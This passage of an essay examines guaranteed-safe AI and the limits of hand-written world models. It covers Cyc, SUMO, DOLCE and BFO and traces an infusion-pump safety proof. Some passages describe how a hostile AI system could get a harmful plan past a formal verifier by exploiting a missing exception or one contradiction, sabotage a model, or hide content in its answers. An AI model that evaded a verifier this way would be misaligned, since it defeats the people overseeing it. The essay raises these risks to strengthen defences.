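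Experts from every field would also have to check work written in terms of infra-Bayesianism, a theory that represents uncertainty with sets of probability distributions. Kolly and Segerie reported that Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, had claimed that only three people in the world fully understood the series of essays on it. A model in that form would be explicit but barely readable. Kolly and Segerie saw some hope in software that hides the difficult mathematics from its users.

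Several readers thought an adequate simulation would be far harder than davidad claimed. Kolly and Segerie had written that the model would need to cover only quantum chemistry and everything above it. A commenter with years of experience in such simulations replied that "only" understated the difficulty. The commenter said that simulating a cube of material one nanometre across could occupy hundreds of processor cores for days, and that researchers still couldn't reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor.

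Another commenter asked what it would take to guarantee that a screen correctly shows which program is running. The model might have to include every undiscovered security flaw in the computer, or engineers might have to verify all its hardware and software. Someone answered that the verifier could reject any action it couldn't prove harmless. That would be safe, but it's unclear how much useful work the AI system could still do.

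A sceptic who had discussed the plan with davidad doubted that anyone could use it to build and run a provably safe robot factory, and wanted small prototypes to test the main assumptions early. In a later review, someone who had helped write an explanation of the plan called the complete lack of prototypes their "number one concern". The original roadmap had included an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", which nobody had built after two years. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy for half a year said they had no idea what the phrase could mean and that Kosoy couldn't guess either.

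### Ammann's reply to critics

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) addresses similar objections. One critic, Andrew Dickson, pointed out that the proofs for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its software and guaranteed nothing about the landing. Ammann agreed that a proof concerns a model and that every model is imperfect. But she argued that an over-approximation can be accurate without being exact, and that it may not require complete data about the initial conditions.

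A model can also leave out fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and Ammann says this was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. The robot is good evidence that a simple model can work, but not that anyone can prove a limit on the model's error, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody had done so here. She suggests monitoring such a system while it runs and switching to a backup controller if reality departs from the model.

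Her most detailed example concerns machines that make DNA to order. Dickson had argued that nobody could predict whether a virus is dangerous without simulating an entire human body. Ammann replied that it is enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, because the virus can't infect anyone if no pair lets it in. She said a model of a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres would be enough for this. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann said that the wider defence system she based on it was beyond current capabilities.

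In a comment on the reply, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had proposed something much simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse to make anything else. The formal model would then have to describe only the machine and the list, not the biology. But the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and that judgement would replace the part of the model that would be hardest to write.

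Ammann also answered the argument from Sutton's bitter lesson, which she reads as favouring learning and search over hard-coded heuristics. Guaranteed-safe AI would use learning and search to help people write models and find proofs. She wouldn't fully automate the modelling, because the AI could then introduce mistakes or deliberately sabotage the model. Experts would work with AI assistants, and ideally people could still audit every part.

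She accepted that the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics. She named electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates and ruled out chatbots. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another of the critics she was answering, complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old.

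A commenter in the discussion with a background in program synthesis asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology to prove that an AI system won't manipulate its users. Another reader suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits and limiting the system's output accordingly. That assumption is easy to read and audit, but the same reader admitted that nobody knows a good value for N.

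### Davidad's view in 2026

By 2026 davidad no longer saw the plan as the main way to prevent a catastrophe. In the podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2026), he said it had depended on every developer with enough computing power agreeing to use AI safely, which he now considered politically infeasible. In 2022 he had estimated that the work would take five to ten years, but it would already have needed to be ready. He now expects many AI systems to be well aligned, and wants to give them tools for proving things to one another so that they can cooperate against dangerous ones. Ammann has taken over the government-funded programme that davidad used to direct. Its focus had already begun to change because AI had advanced faster than davidad expected, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

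He still thinks the plan is technically feasible for narrow uses in which people can reliably audit what counts as a hazard. To keep a hostile system from hiding anything in its answers, people would give it only problems with a single correct solution, adding perhaps fifty tie-breaking criteria to rule out any others. He estimates that such tasks account for 5 to 12 percent of GDP.

In the interview he described the world model as "not a simulator". Someone could use it to prove, for instance, that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent, but not to predict the weather fifteen years ahead. This partly answers the quantum chemist, because a proof about a system's total energy may not require simulating its atoms. The assumptions would all be symbolic and open to inspection. Neural networks could help with the proofs, since checking a proposed solution to an equation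 is often much easier than finding one.

Davidad still expects the assumptions to be manageable because scientific theories are much simpler than engineering designs. This argument is more convincing for systems like power grids, whose physics people know well, than for a hospital, where no scientific theory covers the ways a nurse might misread a form. He also acknowledged that the work on world models was still almost all theory, with nothing yet to try, though he expected some useful tools by the end of 2027.

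He thinks the assumptions would be "barely comprehensible" to the scientific community as a whole, and that many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists would have to audit them with help from AI. If 100,000 scientists each spent a month on this, they would put in more than 8,000 person-years, about four times the labour that had gone into Cyc's knowledge base by 2023.

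## Whether gaps close as a knowledge base grows

A missing axiom is much harder for an auditor to notice than an objectionable one. Lenat expected such gaps to become rare once Cyc was large enough. Lenat (1995) called the first million axioms a "critical mass" that would let the machine gather more knowledge by reading and learning. Critics such as Dreyfus and Sutton gave reasons to expect that new gaps would keep appearing however many the staff filled.

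### The measles and the statue

Lenat's stock example of brittleness is a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a rusty car. The program lacks the premise that only living things fall ill, which its developers left out because no doctor would need it.

Cyc itself made a similar mistake early in the project, when it concluded that a bronze statue was still a statue after being melted into slag. The staff had entered the fact that bronze stays bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but not that a statue must keep roughly its original shape, so the program applied the fact about bronze to the statue. DOLCE handles the same puzzle by treating a vase and its clay as two things.

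Mistakes like this continued as Cyc grew. In the early 2000s, when it had more than a million assertions, Cyc was generating scenarios for a terrorist attack on the Hoover Dam. One of them involved a thousand trained dolphins carrying explosives, even though the dam is on a freshwater lake far from the sea.

Each of these mistakes would take only a line or two to fix, but Lenat and his critics disagreed about how many such lines would be needed in all.

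### How a critical size could exist

An invented calculation shows why this is hard to settle by looking at failures. Suppose that common sense consists of 100 million premises, which is the number of axioms the Cyc team was aiming for in 1990. Suppose also that the second most useful premise comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, which is roughly how word frequencies behave in a long text. If the staff write the most useful premises first, and each argument needs ten premises that come up independently, the results are as follows:

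| Premises written | Chance that the base contains a given premise when needed | Chance that it contains all ten premises of an argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 76% | 6% |
| 10 million | 88% | 27% |
| 30 million | 94% | 52% |
| 100 million | 100% | 100% |

A knowledge base with three-quarters of what it needs still fails at almost every long argument, and most of the improvement comes late. Poor results at a million assertions therefore don't prove that Lenat's plan is hopeless.

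But the critics could point out that ten times the labour only halves the share of missing premises, from 24 to 12 percent. They could also deny that there is a last row, because people keep inventing devices and customs, and each one needs new premises. To decide between the two views, someone would have to give the system comparable tests at several sizes of its knowledge base.

### Pratt's questions

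Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc team in 1994 with a long list of questions. Shawn Stoffer's *CYC: Building HAL* (2000) quotes some typical ones. In one, Tom is 3 inches taller than Dick, Dick is 2 inches taller than Harry, and Cyc has to work out how much taller Tom is than Harry. Pratt also meant to ask whether Tom could be shorter than Dick, or taller than himself.

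Pratt hardly got to use his list, because it was obvious that the questions were far beyond the system. The programmer Hal Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, summarised what Pratt found instead:

| Cyc had | Cyc lacked |
|---|---|
| Bread is food. | Bread is not a drink. |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation. | Hunger and starvation are related. |
| The relative sizes of the planets | The actual sizes of the planets |
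| The Earth has an atmosphere. | The sky is blue. |

It seemed to Finney that everything depended on whether someone had entered the particular fact. Few of the facts led to further conclusions. Cyc did much better at finding inconsistencies in data and connecting databases, as long as its vocabulary covered the subject.

At the time of the visit, Cyc had about half a million rules. *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, which Whitten (1996) compiled with help from other internet users, gives the project's purpose as breaking the brittleness bottleneck "once and for all". But Whitten also reports that some of the team compared asking when Cyc would be complete to asking when a person would be finished, and preferred to ask when it would be useful. That is a sensible way to run a project, but it leaves outsiders no point at which to check whether the gaps have closed.

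One visit can't show a trend, and Pratt himself thought he had arrived with expectations that were too high. A second visit with the same questions would have been more informative. Finney looked for a later outside evaluation but couldn't find one. By 2001 the knowledge base was about three times larger, but he doubted that the growth would have made much difference to what Pratt saw.

### DARPA and the reuse of knowledge

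Another way to look for a critical size is to measure how much existing knowledge helps people add new knowledge. If Lenat was right, each new subject should need fewer new entries than the last, because more of what it depends on is already in the knowledge base.

DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which ran from 1996 to 2000, offered a chance to check whether gaps close as a knowledge base grows. It aimed to show that teams could quickly build systems with more than 100,000 axioms and use them to answer questions. DARPA set a fairly low standard, asking whether systems this large could do interesting work without breaking down as small demonstration programs often had.

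*Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues, 1999) studied reuse during the programme's first year. It found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much people used it. The benefit did not depend simply on how much knowledge was available, so this result is weaker than Lenat's theory requires. A year later, *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) still described reuse as only a possible solution to the expense of encoding knowledge.

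Lenat later reported much better figures from the Cleveland Clinic system, where about 95 percent of the assertions that Cyc used to answer queries were already in the knowledge base. But a high percentage is easier to reach than it sounds, because almost every query uses very general assertions, such as those about time and parts. A single missing medical fact can still make the answer wrong.

Cycorp also claimed success in a Pentagon test in July 1998. Each team received 300 pages of difficult material to enter into its system and then had to answer complicated questions about strategy. According to the company, Cyc scored better than the dozen or so other systems combined. Finney thought this was consistent with Pratt's findings. Cyc's staff were very practised at entering and querying material, but a test on 300 pages they had just entered gives little evidence about common sense that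 nobody has entered.

### Project Halo

Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, ran a stricter test. It wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and answer new questions about it. According to *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010), Vulcan began by asking AI experts to represent 70 pages of advanced placement chemistry, a college-level course taught in American high schools. Vulcan privately meant the test to be hard enough to expose the technology's weaknesses.

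The chosen chemistry suited logic because it required no reasoning about uncertainty and no understanding of diagrams, which was one reason for choosing it over physics. The 70 pages contained nearly 100 laws. Three teams had four months to encode them, with 50 sample questions as a guide. The teams then had two weeks to translate an exam of 100 new questions into their formal languages. A committee checked that the translations hadn't added or lost anything. Vulcan's own staff ran the systems, and three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations separately.

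| | SRI International and partners | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Knowledge engineers and four chemists | Knowledge engineers | Knowledge engineers |
| Starting point | A library of general concepts | Nothing | About 14,000 existing Cyc concepts |
| Multiple-choice questions correct | About 70% | About 70% | Just over 50% |
| Longer, mostly numerical questions | Slightly behind Cycorp | Slightly behind Cycorp | Slightly ahead |
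| Open questions, partly beyond the syllabus | Clearly ahead | Behind SRI | Behind SRI |
| Overall rank for correctness | First | Second | Third, by a small margin |
| Running time | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | Over 12 hours |

Each of the three systems got more than 40 percent of the marks for correctness from most graders. That is about a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, on which the average student gets 2.82. UT Austin's *Project Halo*, a page by one of SRI's partners, concludes that people can build such systems quickly with existing technology and that the systems do very well on hard new questions. That conclusion seems fair for 70 pages of chemistry.

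The result is less encouraging for Lenat's theory. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others, but the extra knowledge gave no measurable advantage. It should have helped most with the open questions, some of which required a little common sense, but SRI did much better than Cycorp on them.

Cycorp's supporters can explain part of the gap. On multiple-choice questions, its program first looked for a proof of one answer and, if that failed, tried to rule out the others. It was sometimes left with two answers and got no marks. SRI also had professional chemists from the start, and the other teams later said they would do the same next time. Cyc may also have contained useful knowledge that its engineers didn't manage to apply in four months, but knowledge that nobody can apply to a question does no more to close the gap than missing knowledge.

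Ontoprise's preparations give a more direct measure of coverage. Its engineers first encoded the textbook without looking at any sample questions and tested the system on the textbook's own exercises. The system could then handle only about 30 percent of Vulcan's sample questions, so they revised the knowledge base until it reached about 70 percent. Its overall score on the exam was lower than that, though part of the exam went beyond the syllabus. Cycorp also started from the general principles in the text and then had to rework much of its encoding to fit the sample questions.

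### Where the Halo systems went wrong

The teams didn't want to judge the systems by scores alone, so together they drew up a classification of failures that let them compare very different programs (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004, *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems*). After the exam, they traced every lost mark to a type of failure.

Many of the systems' answers showed gaps in their knowledge of net ionic equations, which list only the particles that take part in a reaction. In other cases the engineers had written something incorrect, overlooked an assumption or chosen the wrong level of detail. All the teams had trouble with explanations, and some of Cycorp's ran to more than 16 pages.

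One question that defeated all three systems shows how an overlooked assumption works. It asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The pH is −log₁₀ of the concentration of hydrogen ions, and values below 7 are acidic. For a weak acid, students learn to estimate that concentration from the acid's strength K and its own concentration C:

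[H⁺] ≈ √(K × C) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

This gives a pH of about 7.4, which would mean that adding an acid had made pure water alkaline. The formula assumes that all the hydrogen ions come from the acid. Water also supplies about 10⁻⁷, which chemists can usually ignore, but here those ions outnumber the ones from the phenol. With the water included, [H⁺] is about 1.06 × 10⁻⁷ and the pH is 6.97, which is slightly acidic.

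The arithmetic in the first answer is correct. To reject that answer, a system needs either the condition under which the formula holds or the more general knowledge that an acid can't make water alkaline. Lenat hoped that broad knowledge would help systems catch such errors, but Cycorp's much larger knowledge base didn't help its system here.

The pilot cost each team roughly $10,000 a page, or about $700,000 for the whole syllabus. Vulcan next wanted tools that would let scientists write the knowledge themselves. Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* reports that Mark Greaves, who managed the project, said the cost had fallen to $100 a page. The lower cost lets a knowledge base grow faster, but it isn't evidence of whether growth closes the gaps.

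### Thirty million assertions

Cyc grew from about 1.4 million assertions in 2001 to eventually reach about 30 million. That is many times the million that Lenat had first called a critical mass, but the take-off he expected never came.

The number of assertions is a poor measure of coverage. Shortly before Pratt's visit, Cyc's staff had cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundant entries. That may have made it better, since one good rule can replace thousands of facts. A customer's project can also add many assertions without adding any new knowledge about everyday life.

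CycIC, a collection of common-sense questions for testing other AI programs, gives a glimpse of the later system because its makers generated it automatically from Cyc. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, examined the questions for what they revealed about Cyc. He found 247 built on a single template, about whether something would probably be damaged when it hit concrete. He wrote that most of the questions illustrated a huge classification of things and their properties, together with "a random collection of inference techniques".

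Those questions may not represent everything in Cyc, but they fit Pratt's observations from 26 years earlier, when Cyc had many facts and rather few ways to infer one from another.

### A hundred million pairs

Cyc's staff could never have closed the gaps by adding facts one at a time. Lenat and Marcus used the example of 10,000 kinds of living thing, which form about 100 million ordered pairs, such as moose and mouse. Even if one statement covers both orders of a pair, the staff would have to write about 50 million statements. Adding one more kind would take another 10,000, and covering every group of three kinds would take more than 160 billion.

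The staff needed only about 10,000 entries for the Linnaean classification and one rule, that groups don't overlap unless one includes the other. Without shortcuts like this, the project would have been pointless.

The rule is less reliable outside biology. Some rabbits are pets and some roses are weeds, although neither category in each pair includes the other. The gap that Pratt found about bread is hard to fill for the same reason. A rule that food isn't drink would fill it and thousands like it, but soup could count as both.

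Lenat and Marcus thought that even rules that sound certain almost always have exceptions. One of their examples was that every person has a biological mother, who is a different and older person. If that were always true, an infinite number of people would already have been born. They thought even the rules of chess are true only for now, since the game gained a new rule about draws in 2014.

A rule that covers 100 million pairs and is right 99.999 percent of the time still has a thousand exceptions for someone to find. Some exceptions have exceptions of their own, like the gym teacher with a broken leg.

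General rules can therefore turn a missing answer into a wrong one. Before anyone enters the rule about food and drink, a program can't determine whether soup is a drink, so its user knows that something is missing. Once the rule is entered, the program answers that soup isn't a drink and gives a reason. The mistake about the melted statue was of the same kind. As a knowledge base grows through general rules, it fails to answer less often, but more of its remaining gaps produce wrong answers, which don't show the user that anything is missing.

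### A gap in a safety proof

The same distinction matters for safety models. In ordinary logic, leaving out an axiom is harmless in itself, because axioms rule out possibilities. A model with fewer axioms allows more behaviours, and the verifier must prove that all of them are safe. If the engineers of the infusion pump leave out axiom 4, which limits the motor's error, the verifier has to allow for any flow rate. It then finds no proof, and the engineers look for what is missing.

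A missing exception does the opposite. Axiom 4 limits the flow into the vein to 1.05 times the commanded rate. If the tube kinks, the motor keeps pushing and the drug builds up under pressure behind the kink. When a nurse straightens the tube, the extra drug enters the vein much faster than axiom 4 allows. If the pump is running at its maximum, an extra half millilitre raises the next hour's dose from 6.98 milligrams to about 7.5, above the limit of 7.

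The verifier will still report that the pump is safe. Every step of the proof is valid, but the proof only covers a pump whose tube never kinks. No error message appears because the model is internally consistent. The first answer to the phenol question looked odd to anyone who knew that acids have a pH below 7, but a dose of 6.98 milligrams looks correct.

Engineers can guard against sudden surges by widening axiom 4, but to choose the width they have to think of kinked tubes or something else that causes a surge at least as large. Over-approximation works well for errors of uncertain size but offers much less protection against events nobody has imagined.

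### What would show that coverage is converging

For a safety model, the most useful evidence would be a series of first attempts. Outsiders would write a batch of realistic cases and keep them from the model's builders until the test. The builders would then run the unchanged model on them and publish how often it left out something that mattered. They could then repair the model and test it on a new batch. Ontoprise's 30 percent was a figure of this kind, but for only one batch. If the share of cases the model handled at the first attempt rose from 30 to 60 to 95 percent over successive batches of equal difficulty, Lenat's view would look right, at least for that subject. If each new batch revealed about as many omissions as the last, the critics' view would look right.

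Reviewers can also estimate how much is still missing, using a method worked out by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good that needs only a count of how often each item has appeared so far. Suppose reviewers read reports of pump accidents and note every premise they need to explain what happened. If they record 2,000 uses of premises and 300 premises appear only once, the probability that the next use will involve a premise they haven't seen is about 300/2,000, or 15 percent. If they continue to 20,000 uses and only 200 premises have appeared just once, the probability falls to about 1 percent.

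It would also help to test the general knowledge separately, by running the same system on the same cases with and without its common-sense axioms. Halo came close to this, but the three teams differed in so many other ways that nobody can say how much Cyc's extra knowledge helped.

All these measurements assume that future cases resemble past ones. A capable AI system searching for a plan that passes the verifier doesn't pick cases at random, and it may find one that passes only because the model is missing an exception. People and AI systems would therefore also need to attack the model on purpose, looking for plans that pass the verifier but would cause harm. If coverage is converging, equally skilled attackers should take longer to find such a plan in each successive round.

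## Whether a large hand-written theory can be kept consistent and correct

Someone who adds an axiom to fill a gap in a model may contradict an existing axiom. Cyc's staff could tolerate such contradictions, but a safety proof requires a consistent model. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a verifier could use a contradictory model to prove any system safe.

### Proving anything in four lines

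The four axioms of the infusion-pump model are consistent. One of them, axiom 1, says that the patient's weight stays the same throughout the treatment. Suppose a nurse enters 70 kilograms on Monday and a colleague enters 68 on Wednesday, because the patient has lost some fluid. A verifier can now reason as follows:

1. The patient weighs 70 kilograms (Monday's entry and axiom 1).
2. The patient does not weigh 70 kilograms (Wednesday's entry and axiom 1).
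3. Either the patient weighs 70 kilograms or the pump is safe at any flow rate (from line 1, since "A or B" is true whenever A is true).
4. The pump is safe at any flow rate (from lines 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out the first half of line 3).

Every step of the proof is valid, but the verifier could just as easily prove that the pump is dangerous at any flow rate, because anything follows from a contradiction. A capable AI system trying to get a dangerous plan approved would need to find only one contradiction, anywhere in the model.

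A theorem prover usually assumes that the statement to be proved is false and looks for a contradiction. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2017) recommend checking whether the resulting proof uses that assumption. If it doesn't, the axioms themselves conflict. This check would expose the four lines above, but it would miss a proof that uses only Monday's entry. That proof looks normal, yet it allows the pump to deliver 6.98 milligrams an hour to a patient whose limit has fallen to 6.8.

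Over-approximation helps here because a looser axiom rules out less, so fewer entries can contradict it. The engineers could replace axiom 1 with the statement that the weight never falls below 65 kilograms. Both entries would then be consistent with it, as weights on different days. The code would cap commands at 6.175 millilitres an hour, and the patient would get at most 6.48 milligrams, which is slightly less painkiller than before but safe at either weight.

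### What Cyc gave up for breadth

A proof certificate is a record of a proof that a separate program can check. People who rely on one need three things that Lenat gave up:

| What Cyc gave up | What its staff gained | What a certificate loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across the whole knowledge base | They could enter conflicting views in separate microtheories. | A verifier may be able to prove anything. |
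| Completeness | They could use a very expressive language and still get fast answers. | Failing to find a contradiction doesn't show that there is none. |
| Conclusions that stay fixed | They could write rules that have exceptions. | New information can cancel the guarantee. |

In classical logic, adding an axiom never removes a theorem, but in default reasoning, new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. A Cyc-like program might conclude that the drug is flowing freely because tubes are usually clear, then withdraw the conclusion when a nurse reports a kink. That is sensible, but a certificate issued an hour earlier would rest on the withdrawn conclusion. In classical logic, the engineers would have to prove something narrower, for example that the dose stays under the limit *if* the tube is clear. That theorem still holds after the nurse's report, and anyone who reads it knows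 to check the tube.

Cyc's approach copes better with the two weights because the newer entry can override the older one. The classical model doesn't allow this, so its developers have to find the conflict and repair it. Researchers have tested how well they can do this in a large theory, using the upper ontologies.

### Contradictions in SUMO

Horrocks and Voronkov (2006), in *Reasoning Support for Expressive Ontology Languages Using a Theorem Prover*, adapted the theorem prover Vampire to work with thousands of axioms at once. They tried it on several versions of SUMO, which then had about 5,000 axioms, and found contradictions in every version.

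One of these concerned the function that makes a list out of any number of items. SUMO classed it among the relations that take a varying number of arguments, which under one of its axioms have no fixed number. SUMO also classed it among the "total valued" relations, which by definition did have a fixed number, so the two classifications contradicted each other.

Another contradiction came from an ontology of terrorism with about 18,000 axioms. Its authors had accidentally given two attacks the same name, and recorded zero deaths for one attack and two for the other. These entries conflicted only because the ontology also contained a general rule that each attack has a single death count. From the entries and the rule, Vampire derived 0 = 2 in 1.7 seconds, generating more than 60,000 formulas in the process.

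Ordinary use may never reveal contradictions in a large ontology. The theorem prover Vampire typically answered a question about SUMO within a second because it could concentrate on axioms related to the question, but a search for contradictions has no question to guide it. Horrocks and Voronkov suggested that large ontologies become inconsistent because their authors use the same symbol in different senses, understand the subject differently, or don't know logic well.

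People believed SUMO was consistent until a competition between theorem provers showed otherwise. Its maintainers repaired it more than once, correcting the contradictions that people reported, but others turned up. Schulz and colleagues, who included SUMO's co-creator Adam Pease, examined a repaired version with 55,588 formulas covering 30 subject areas. They picked out symbols, gathered the axioms needed to define each one, and gave a theorem prover three seconds to find a contradiction in each of the resulting 48,600 sets.

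The prover found contradictions in 653 sets of axioms, and one faulty axiom contributed to all of them. The axiom was meant to define the union of two sets, but its author had confused being a *member* of a set with being an *instance* of a class. Once Schulz and colleagues removed it, they found no more contradictions, but some may remain because the prover had run out of time on about 85 percent of the sets.

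They also found two contradictions in a fragment of OpenCyc. One involved seven axioms, two of which mixed up kinds of stuff that exist in time with kinds of geographical region.

### How much a clean result is worth

Schulz and colleagues measured how many errors their method misses. They took 146,700 formulas from Mizar, a library of mathematics in which a program has checked every proof, and found no contradictions. Then they damaged more than 6,000 of the formulas by deleting the assumption that something is not empty or not zero, which a mathematician could easily forget.

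The prover looked for contradictions in 3,600 sets of formulas, and a script repaired any damaged formulas it had used. After seven rounds the prover seemed to have finished, but it found one more in the eleventh. By the fifteenth it had exposed 53 damaged formulas. Vampire then exposed another 29. Both are good provers, but when they stopped finding contradictions, 3,188 damaged formulas remained in the same sets. They had found under 3 percent of the damaged formulas. Some of the rest may be harmless, since a theorem can hold without an assumption that its author included.

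### Typos and idle axioms

Researchers at the University of the Basque Country maintain Adimen-SUMO, which covers about 88 percent of SUMO's top and middle levels in a form that ordinary theorem provers can use. *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet* (Álvez, Lucio and Rigau, 2017) tested it with about 7,500 pairs of opposite statements built from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. For example, one statement in a pair is that planning sometimes results in a plan, and the other is that it never does. A good ontology should imply the true statement and not the false one.

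An earlier set of such questions had revealed no defects in version 2.4. Álvez, Hermo and colleagues then generated tests from the axioms themselves in *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies* (2017). For an axiom of the form "if A, then B", one test is the statement that A never happens. If a prover can derive that statement, the ontology has a defect, because nobody would write a rule about something that can't happen.

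One such rule was meant to classify whatever someone conducts in orchestral conducting as an orchestra. Because of a mistyped variable, it classified the *act* of conducting as an orchestra. Under other axioms, an act can't be an orchestra, so the prover concluded that nobody ever conducts anything. Another rule made any two members of a brood siblings, but its author forgot to require that the two be different, so every member was its own sibling. Under another axiom, nothing can be its own sibling, so it followed that no brood has any members.

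The prover derived 7,991 of the 7,996 statements that should not have followed from version 2.4, as would be expected if the theory were contradictory. Álvez and colleagues needed nine rounds of testing and repair, in which they corrected 21 typos, 17 wrong axioms, 3 redundant axioms and 47 redundant parts of axioms. They also corrected 24 defective axioms found in preliminary tests. The prover derived none of the 8,010 unwanted statements from the repaired version, 2.6. It refuted 6,698 of them and couldn't settle the other 1,312. The refutations used about half of the axioms, so the tests provide little evidence about the rest.

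It is encouraging that a small team with good tools found and fixed many mistakes, most of them trivial. But version 2.4 had answered its earlier questions without any sign of trouble, so answering questions well is poor evidence that a model's axioms are sound.

### Proving that DOLCE is consistent

A prover may find no contradiction only because it hasn't searched for long enough. To *prove* a set of axioms consistent, logicians usually describe an imaginary world in which every axiom is true, since contradictory axioms can't all be true in any world. Logicians call such a world a model, but "example world" avoids confusion with a world model.

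*A Modular Consistency Proof for DOLCE* (Kutz and Mossakowski, 2011) reports that programs searched for several weeks without finding an example world for the whole ontology. Even for DOLCE's theory of parts alone, the programs found no example world with more than four indivisible things.

Kutz and Mossakowski therefore divided the ontology into 38 pieces. A program found an example world for the first piece, which describes time. For each of the other 37, they proved that any world satisfying the pieces it builds on can be extended to satisfy the new piece. This proved the whole ontology consistent without a search for a complete world.

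Choosing the pieces took skill. Their first division followed DOLCE's own structure, and it failed late in the work because the axioms about which things depend on others connected distant parts of the ontology. They started again from the most specific categories and worked upwards. They also noticed that DOLCE requires every combination of an event and a state to count as one or the other, which some modelers might reject. A single search would probably have missed this.

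They warned that a consistency proof can mean little, because a world in which nearly every category is empty easily satisfies most of DOLCE's axioms without showing that the ontology can describe anything. Álvez and colleagues later found an example. They translated an older version of DOLCE into 257 axioms, and Vampire proved them consistent, but adding any particular thing, such as one person or one vase, makes the theory contradictory. The translation also defined proper inclusion so that one category properly includes another only if it both includes and doesn't include it. A separate, simplified version of DOLCE had only trivial redundancies, so the problem may not lie in the ontology's basic ideas. But a safety model with the same flaw would pass a consistency check in the laboratory and become contradictory when a nurse entered the first patient.

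### BFO and TUpper

In *Foundational ontologies meet automatic theorem provers*, Garbacz (2022) ran similar checks on several upper ontologies with an ordinary laptop and a public collection of provers. The 2020 version of BFO has 369 axioms in the form Garbacz used. No program could find a contradiction or show that there was none. One program ran out of memory while trying worlds with seven things, although BFO's axioms require at least 35.

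Garbacz then removed the axioms one at a time and tested the rest for consistency. Every test ran out of time except the one that left out the axiom that every universal has an instance at some time. Vampire proved the remaining 368 axioms consistent in less than a second. The omitted axiom expresses the realist requirement that makes it awkward for BFO to describe accidents that have never happened.

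BFO's developers do have a consistency proof. According to NCOR's *BFO 2020*, the published files include the example world used in the proof, and the ISO/IEC (2021) standard has a clause on how the developers demonstrated consistency. So the developers could supply a world that the programs hadn't found. Checking a given world is usually much easier than finding one, which is also why proof certificates are practical.

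TUpper did worse. Specialists wrote its axioms about the order of moments, which is a fairly simple subject, but in the version that Garbacz tested, the axioms contradict each other. One says that every moment comes before some moment. Another says that every moment except the end of time comes before the end of time. Together they imply that the end of time comes before a moment that comes before it, which TUpper's other axioms rule out. Garbacz took the files from a public repository and had to repair broken links in them, so the version that ISO published a year later may not have the problem.

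### Size

| Theory | Axioms or formulas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DOLCE, older version in translation | 257 | Proved consistent, but contradictory once it contains any particular thing |
| BFO 2020 | 369 | Undecided by provers; its developers supply an example world |
| DOLCE, simplified version | 416 | Proved consistent, with a division into pieces designed by hand |
| SUMO, versions tested by 2006 | About 5,000 | Contradictory |
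| Adimen-SUMO 2.6 | 7,432 | No defects found after nine rounds of repair; not proved consistent |
| Ontology of terrorism | About 18,000 | Contradictory |
| SUMO with 30 subject areas | 55,588 | Contradictory; nothing more found after removing one axiom |
| Mizar | 146,700 | No contradiction found |

The ontologies that have been proved consistent have a few hundred axioms each. Cyc has 30 million assertions, about 70,000 times as many as the simplified version of DOLCE. AI systems have become far better at finding proofs since these tests, so the sizes reflect what researchers could manage at the time and aren't necessarily a permanent limit.

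Mizar is the largest theory in the table and appears to be the soundest, so size can't be the whole explanation. Contributors to Mizar add definitions and theorems, and the program accepts a theorem only if it is proved from what is already in the library. Almost everything in the library therefore follows from a small foundation, whereas ontology authors mostly add new assumptions. A safety model built like Mizar, with a few physical assumptions and many derived results, should be much easier to keep consistent than one built like SUMO. This approach suits the pump's motor better than the nurse, because nobody can derive what a nurse will do from a few principles.

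Auditors can also avoid checking the whole theory. In classical logic a proof depends only on the axioms it uses, and a certificate lists them. The proof for the pump uses four axioms. If those four are true, the conclusion is true even if the hospital's model contradicts itself elsewhere. Auditors could therefore ask for an example world that satisfies just those axioms, which is feasible for a few hundred. This resembles Lenat's idea that a knowledge base needs only local consistency, but here "local" means the premises of one proof, which a program can identify exactly.

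### A consistent model that is false

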